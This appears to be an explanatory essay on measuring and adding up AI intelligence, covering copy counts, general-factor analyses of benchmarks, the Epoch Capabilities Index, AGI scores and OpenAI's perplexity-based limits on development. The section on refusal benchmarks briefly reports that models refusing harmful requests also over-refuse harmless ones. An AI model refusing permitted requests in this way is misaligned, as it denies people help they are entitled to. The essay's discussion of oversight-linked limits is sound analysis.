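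Intelligence has some evidence of the first kind, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But it has no laws comparable to those involving temperature, so a psychologist could stretch the upper half of the IQ scale without contradicting any law of nature. Altman's formula could become such a law if there were a way to measure a model's intelligence without relying on the formula. The history of temperature therefore shows only that someone might meet Michell's demand in future.

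The comparison with temperature also gives a reason not to total intelligence. Combining two litres of water, each at 300 kelvin, doubles the heat energy but leaves the temperature at 300 kelvin, so physicists add up the energy. If intelligence resembles temperature, a data centre with a million copies of a model is as intelligent as one copy, and we can total only something else, such as the work the copies do.

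### Speed, number and quality

It isn't obvious what counts as one copy. In an interview with the philosopher Tim Crane in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) remarks that a model with hundreds of thousands of simultaneous users has "all sorts of different perspectives". It is hard to say whether that makes it one mind, many minds or none, but estimates of work can avoid the question by counting the tasks running at the same time.

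The model can still do some of those tasks faster or better than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to surpass the human mind. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

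Headcounts of digital workers usually multiply speed by number, so 30 copies at human speed and one copy at 30 times human speed both count as 30 workers. Either would finish 30 separate one-day tasks in a day. If each task depends on the result of the one before, the fast copy still needs one day, but the slow copies need 30 days. Extra speed can therefore replace extra copies more often than the reverse, except where the work has to wait for something outside the computer, such as an experiment.

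Whether numbers can replace quality is harder to answer, and a 1999 chess game offers evidence on both sides. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played White over the internet against the World, a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part and chose the team's moves by vote. Each side had a day for each move, and Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the World, a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on its moves. If playing strength added up, he would have had no chance. But the World also played far better than most of its voters could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The voters improved on their individual play by sharing and checking analysis in an online forum, where some posted lines of play and others looked for refutations. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who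 was one of four official advisers, organised much of this analysis, and the vote usually followed her recommendation.

The game shows that a large group can outplay its typical member if it has a good way to find and check its best ideas, and that 50,000 players can still lose to one. It can't show how much the crowd itself contributed, because strong players took part in the analysis. Kasparov also acknowledged reading the forum during the game.

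### Repeated tries

Checking is easiest when a task has a clear test of success, as when a program must pass a set of automated tests. A weak system can then make up for low quality with many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten independent attempts and 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% in 100. For that task, a hundred copies of the system are as good as one system that succeeds 63% of the time, though running them costs a hundred times as much as a single attempt.

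The calculation is wrong when the copies fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on one task in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, it will almost certainly have solved the tasks it can solve, but those are only 10% of all tasks. In the extreme case, the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, so 100 attempts achieve no more than one attempt does. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they are likely to share many of their failures.

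The test must also be reliable. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, then 100 attempts at a 1% success rate produce on average one good solution and 0.99 bad ones that pass, so an accepted solution has only about a 50% chance of being good. Repeated attempts improve quality only where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a critique of that scenario, argues that keeping the best of several attempts probably won't help much with real software work, which is harder to evaluate than benchmark tasks.

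### Diminishing returns and coordination

Extra copies add less in research and large software projects than on separate tasks, where they add up fully, but more than in a single chess game. Economists often describe research with a formula from growth models that follow Charles Jones's work in the 1990s, in which new ideas per year are proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers working in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the ideas, for example because several of them make the same discovery. The table shows how much output grows as the number of researchers grows.

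| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

If AI researchers matched all human researchers in number and ability, L would double. With λ at 0.5, the flow of ideas would rise by only 41%.

It isn't clear whether λ would be higher or lower for AI copies than for people. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, whereas the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. But copies are more likely than people to pursue the same idea at the same time.

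In software, adding people can even reduce output. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, the team has to divide the work again, and a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate.

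Suppose six engineers have 12 person-months of work left and would finish in two months. Their manager adds four newcomers, who spend a month learning and take up half the time of four veterans. The team completes 4 person-months of work that month instead of 6. That leaves 8, and dividing the work again adds 2, for a total of 10. The team also now has 45 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, up from 15. If coordination takes a tenth of everyone's time, the ten engineers complete 9 person-months of work a month and need another 1.1 months. The project takes about 2.1 months, slightly longer than it would have without the newcomers.

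Brooks's law should be weaker for AI. A copy can read a large program in minutes, so it needs little training in anything the team has written down. But 100 copies working on the same program still form 4,950 pairs, and if any two copies make incompatible decisions, someone has to find and fix the conflict.

### How AI 2027 converts copies into coders

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, apply discounts like these to AI research. They imagine an AI company that could run 30 times as many copies of a superhuman coder as it has human researchers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Multiplying the two gives 900, but Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become only about 100 times faster. Speed accounts for a factor of 30, so the number of copies contributes at most a further factor of 3.3. In the economists' formula, that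 would make λ no higher than about 0.35. They expect AI research as a whole to speed up only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that uses this forecast, explicitly converts copies of an AI model into human coders. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which the scenario counts as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, or four copies of Agent-3 per coder. But in a note on the same passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that each superhuman coder has roughly eight copies of Agent-3 running inside it, which would make only 25,000 coders.

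The 50,000 coders, working at 30 times normal speed, would equal 1.5 million top coders at normal speed. In the scenario they make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, so they expect the overall rate of progress to roughly double.

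These numbers are judgments rather than measurements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuition. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes their newer model, which predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the delay comes from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress don't assume that the contributions of copies add up.

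### When totals are valid

The best case for totals adds up labour and leaves intelligence out. Economists combine unlike workers by counting efficiency units. If one packer fills 40 boxes an hour and another fills 20, an hour of the first counts as two hours of the second. The total is

total labour = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + …,

where h is the number of hours each worker works and e is the worker's efficiency, such as boxes per hour. The digital workers in the earlier estimates are efficiency units too, with weights based on tokens, computing power or hours.

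This total is valid if and only if output depends on the sum alone, whatever the mix of people and AI copies. The workers must make the same product to the same standard, and the number of AI hours that replaces one human hour must stay the same however many people and copies are at work. Economists call such workers perfect substitutes. Output needn't be proportional to the total. People and copies can be perfect substitutes in research even if λ is 0.5, although their combined output is then not the sum of what each would produce alone. Outputs can be added in that way only if each worker's output doesn't depend on how many others are working.

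The weights used to convert AI copies into an equivalent number of people hold only for a fixed task. Suppose that in a day a person can answer 100 customer requests or draft 10 contracts, while an AI copy can answer 500 requests or draft 5 contracts of the same quality. A firm has 30 people and 20 copies. If all of them answer requests, the copies count as 100 people and supply 77% of the labour. If all of them draft contracts, the copies count as 10 people and supply 25%.

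Prices allow the two tasks to be combined. At $2 per request and $20 per contract, a person produces $200 of work a day on either task. Ten copies answering requests produce as much value as 50 people, and ten copies drafting contracts produce as much as 5, so the 20 copies count as 55 people. This method works best when market prices reflect what each worker adds to output.

If cheap AI then lowers the price of a request to 40 cents, a copy that answers requests earns only $200 a day, the same as a person who drafts contracts. The 20 copies now count as 15 people, although they do the same work as before. Brock similarly objects to defining intelligence by what it earns, because a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. Statisticians who compile national accounts also have to add up unlike goods while prices change, so they value output at the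 prices of a fixed year. Someone counting AI labour could do the same, as long as nobody interprets the result as an amount of intelligence.

Fixing clearly described bugs in separate programs comes close to meeting the condition for a valid total if good automated tests can check the fixes. An AI copy that fixes three times as many such bugs as an engineer can count as three engineers on that task. Designing a new system does not meet the condition, because what another designer adds depends on what the others have already decided.

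## One score for many abilities

Adding up many kinds of work requires either prices, which change, or a single score for each system's general ability. Psychologists have scored people this way for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject or mental test tended to do well in others, even when the tests had little content in common. A correlation measures the strength of such a link, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (one score predicts the other perfectly).

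Spearman explained the pattern by splitting each score into two parts. One comes from a general factor, g, which affects every test, and the other is specific to that test:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part.

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. Then vocabulary's loading is √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles.

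Three tests usually allow a solution like this, so checking the explanation requires a fourth. A memory test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the other three. If the real correlations are very different, one factor isn't enough to explain them. Researchers now use software to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (a measure of how much its scores differ) that g accounts for. That share is 81% for vocabulary and 36% for memory.

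A general factor need not be a single thing in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise if the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large random sample of them. Any two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. The most widely used model of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, keeps a general factor but places other abilities below it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory has 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory, and more than 80 narrow ones.

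### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) did this with 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the models' parameter counts.

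AI models' scores on different tests may correlate simply because bigger models tend to be better at everything. Age has a similar effect in children. Among pupils aged 6 to 16, reading scores correlate with shoe size because both increase with age, and most of the correlation disappears when the pupils compared are the same age.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tests shared, and it correlated with model size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a scaling law would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the general factor but not all.

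Zhu (2026) extended the check to leading commercial models in *One Capability or Many?*, which also reports the figures from both earlier studies. Developers rarely publish the size of these models, so Zhu used their release dates instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. In July 2026, the data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

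Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor, and removing the effect of date cut the factor's share to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points and reported the fall of 14.9 as a miss. With so few configurations, the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. Adjusting for date also removes the effect of genuine improvements in newer models.

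Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks based on paid professional work or multi-step tool use measure an ability of their own. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. In a second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work and tool-use benchmarks, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically clear with the best-fitting methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between the models, but that leaderboards should still publish the separate scores.

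The number of abilities researchers find depends partly on their rule for when to stop extracting factors. Zhu cites one study that found three abilities in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models.

### Whether benchmarks measure separate abilities

A high correlation between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark could mean that a general ability drives both, or that the benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Scores on such a test should correlate more with scores on tests of the same thing than with scores on tests of other things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity.

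Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. After dropping eight that were too easy or too sensitive to answer formatting, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Among the capability benchmarks, only those for summarisation formed a distinct group.

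Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted them using either one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the prediction by 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct abilities in these models, the improvement should have been larger for the mixed pairs.

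This result is consistent with a strong general factor, which Desai and colleagues did not remove before making their comparisons. But in their analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether another language model graded them, the effect of the shared concept disappeared. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect models' skill at a type of test.

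Scores also don't always rise together on benchmarks that measure something other than capabilities. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so the models that do best on refusal benchmarks tend to do worst on benchmarks of excessive refusal. Averaging the two scores would hide both results.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index of AI progress has to compare models that never took the same tests. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Their solution, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from educational testing:

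expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As its capability rises further, the expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards 100%, and α determines how steep the curve is.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score on ARC-AGI is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%. Its expected score on WeirdML is 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

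None of the three quantities is known beforehand, so Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the published scores. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on only one or the other. For example, if model A was tested only on an old benchmark and model C only on a new one, the scores of a model B tested on both show how much harder the new benchmark is, so A and C can be compared.

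Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By the formula, a model with that score should get more than 99% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so a better model could hardly score higher on ARC-AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched the record.

Small differences on the index often don't show which model is better. In a table from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6) and Grok 4 scored 147.4 (interval 144.6 to 150.0), so their intervals overlap. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified intervals, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

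### What an ECI point means

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero is arbitrary. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4 scored 1.60, which makes GPT-5 look 1.66 times as capable. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, but the ratio falls to 12.65 ÷ 11.60 = 1.09. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by a constant and dividing the slopes by it changes no prediction either. To fix the scale, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

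The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that depends on the assumed shape of the curves relating the ECI to benchmark scores. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The effect of a point also varies by benchmark, with a ten-point increase multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML.

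Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability used in many tasks. But an IQ of 100 is the average of a group of people, whereas both of the ECI's reference points are AI models. The calculation uses no human scores, so an ECI of 174 doesn't show whether a model is above or below human level.

METR's time horizon links the index indirectly to human work. It measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still held, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, a 16% rise in the index, would correspond to a time horizon about 28 times as long.

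Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For a claim about software alone, the software engineering index is more relevant, though it has the same arbitrary zero.

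### Averages of chosen benchmarks

Many other indices average the scores on a chosen set of benchmarks. An average is easier to understand than a fitted curve, but whoever compiles it has to decide how much each benchmark counts. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 50 in vision, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for 60%, A leads by 74 to 72. A leads whenever coding's weight is above about 56%, and the scores can't be used to determine which weight is right.

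Real rankings differ in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra, its equal on the ECI, was three points behind. What goes into an average also changes over time. Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index in October 2026. Zvi thought the new version made much more sense, as he wrote in *AI #192*, but scores from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable.

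The ECI estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is, but Epoch still influences the weighting by choosing which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves has nearly the same effect as doubling its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

### The AGI score

Starting from a theory of human abilities can make the choice less arbitrary. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from CHC theory, adapted human tests to measure them and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that passes every test gets an AGI score of 100%.

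| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (AGI score) | 27% | 57% |

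Unlike the ECI, this score has a human reference point. However, each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a system far better than any adult at mathematics would get the same 10 points for it as GPT-5. A score of 57% doesn't mean GPT-5 is worth 0.57 of an adult. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

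Basing the score on a theory of human abilities prevents developers from leaving out the areas where their model is weak. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recognizes this advantage, but distinguishes the ten abilities, which psychologists had established independently of AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. CHC theory does not say that the ten abilities matter equally.

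Hendrycks and colleagues left physical abilities, such as motor skill and touch, out of the score because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so a language model with no body would score only 50% even with full marks for every cognitive ability.

### Penalising gaps

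GPT-5 got 57% even though it scored zero on storing long-term memories. The arithmetic mean allows this because points gained on one ability make up for points lost on another. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, doesn't allow a zero to be made up for at all. The two means can rank the same systems in opposite orders:

| Scores on four abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
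|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90, 90, 90, 0 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 |

The specialist has a higher arithmetic mean than the all-rounder in every row, but a higher geometric mean only when its weakest score is above about 18.

The right mean depends on the work. Suppose the scores are success rates. If each task needs only one of the four abilities, and each ability is needed equally often, the specialist with a zero completes 67.5% of tasks and the all-rounder 60%. If each job needs all four abilities in turn, the specialist completes none and the all-rounder completes 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%. If a human colleague can take over the fourth step, the specialist is the better choice. The arithmetic mean is therefore better suited to scoring an AI that assists a worker than one that replaces the worker.

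Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability. He uses a family of means that includes both of the above:

mean_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises gaps even more. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

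Penalizing gaps is reasonable, but the size of the penalty depends partly on how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. His reported geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 corresponds to replacing its zero with a millionth of full marks. A thousandth would give about 31%, and leaving the zero in place would give 0%. The geometric mean also rises sharply with small improvements in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

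As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because scores on any benchmark depend on how hard its designers made the questions.

### Whether one score is a fair summary

The best argument for a single score is that it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. For someone who has to choose a model for varied work and can't test it, a broad index is generally a better guide than a single benchmark.

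A single score may suit models better than it suits people. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and science. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people had also done, creative ability was more general in the models than in the people, so skill at humour is a better guide to skill at storytelling in a model than in a person.

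But the size of a general factor depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose ten small models score around 20 on both a coding test and a vision test, and ten large models score around 80 on both. Within each group, scores vary by about 5 points and the two skills are unrelated. The correlation across all twenty models is about 0.97, but someone who studied only the large models would find no general factor.

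The strength of the general factor also depends on the choice of tests. Zhu's main analysis includes no image benchmark, because requiring a score on the only one available would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. The Claude models departed from Ho and colleagues' single scale on image tests, so including more of these tests might have produced a weaker general factor.

The correlations may also reflect how companies build models. Developers use much of the same public text, increase size and data together, and train each new model on many skills at once. All of its scores then rise together, even if getting better at coding doesn't improve its chemistry. A developer that spent its whole budget on coding would break this pattern, and Epoch warns that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. The factor may therefore not describe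 future models if developers change what they train for. But this doesn't make it less real than the factor in people, whose abilities also develop together through schooling.

The more serious problem with adding up intelligence is that factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers. If every model gained 10 points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. If every model scored zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on storing long-term memories, that test would have no variance and the analysis would have to leave it out. A general factor can therefore be very strong among models that all lack an ability most people have.

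ECI scores rise when all models improve, provided the benchmarks stay the same. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, so adding up the scores of many copies of a model would give a meaningless total.

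## Prediction error as a measure of model intelligence

Capability indices depend on benchmarks, which researchers have to replace as models improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text they haven't seen, a measure that needs no test questions. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this measure "our closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

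### Perplexity and log-perplexity

As a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers score the model by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average error per token:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this number. Lower is better for both.

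Suppose the next three tokens in a program are "return", "total" and a semicolon, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. Then

log-perplexity = (0.22 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had to choose between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Surprises are costly, since a token that the model thought had a 0.1% chance adds ten times as much error as one with a 50% chance.

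Pachocki also describes a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in little space, because a token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. In the example, "return" takes 0.32 bits and "total" takes 2 bits.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 but didn't state the base of the logarithm. It is almost certainly the natural logarithm, because he equates the measure with cross-entropy loss, which developers normally calculate that way. On that assumption, his figures convert as follows:

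| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token | New capability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

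The average in the fourth column is a geometric mean. These small differences multiply over a text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 is 0.08 per token, so it gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3,000 (e^8) times higher.

The models had to predict OpenAI's own code. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of the code and kept it out of the training data. Pachocki said he chose these numbers because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its progress. He also conceded that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

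Testing on code weakens the case that the score measures general intelligence. A developer that trains its new model on more code will usually get better predictions of code, even if the model improves at nothing else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection and also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts that it is an artefact in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but grants that OpenAI had little held-out data.

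A model's prediction errors on different kinds of text aren't comparable. In *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024), three small models generally had lower perplexity on mathematics than on ordinary language, although mathematics appeared to be harder for them to learn.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) provides some evidence against Ord's objection about code. It measured how well open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, predicted web text, code and a mixture of other data. Models that predicted one of these well usually predicted the others well too. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this check on its models, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the published scores.

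### Why one number might be enough

Pachocki's argument starts from how developers build a model. They first pretrain it to predict a huge body of text, then use prompts and further training to bring out abilities it already has. If that is right, most new capabilities come from better prediction, and one number can track them.

Prediction plausibly requires intelligence. A model that has never seen the problem "17 × 24 =" can give a high probability to 408 coming next only if it can multiply. To predict the next line of a proof, it may have to work out the next step.

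The history of OpenAI's models fits this account. GPT-2 set a record for perplexity on older test data and could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. OpenAI's researchers gave their models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that the important results began when they switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

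A measure of prediction error also stays useful longer than a benchmark. By the time of GPT-4, models had mastered most of the benchmarks from GPT-3's time, and giving GPT-2 most of today's benchmarks would make little sense. But all these models can predict the same text, so they can be compared without the statistical links between old and new tests that capability indices use.

Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but says it doesn't show that lower prediction error caused them. The models were improving in many ways at the same time, so almost any measure of progress would have correlated with the results.

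The score also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. A score of 0.70 would therefore show that a new model predicts OpenAI's code better than earlier models, but not whether it can, for example, break into a bank.

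### Using the score to limit AI development

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure, along with others, to agree on limits that they won't exceed until they can monitor their models better. For example, they might first have to develop a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He is especially worried about AI systems that do research on pretraining, which he thinks could produce a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

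Altman and Brockman adopted the proposal and said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if a developer didn't.

A limit on prediction error has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because every year developers find ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment that Zvi quotes, but doubted that perplexity is exactly the right metric.

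However, developers could deliberately make their models' scores worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text with such a token, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. Less obvious tricks might be hard to detect.

### Progress after pretraining

Prediction error also doesn't measure the effect of anything developers do after pretraining. A reasoning model can solve much harder problems than its base model (the model right after pretraining) because it works through intermediate steps before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that working through these steps doesn't lower the model's perplexity.

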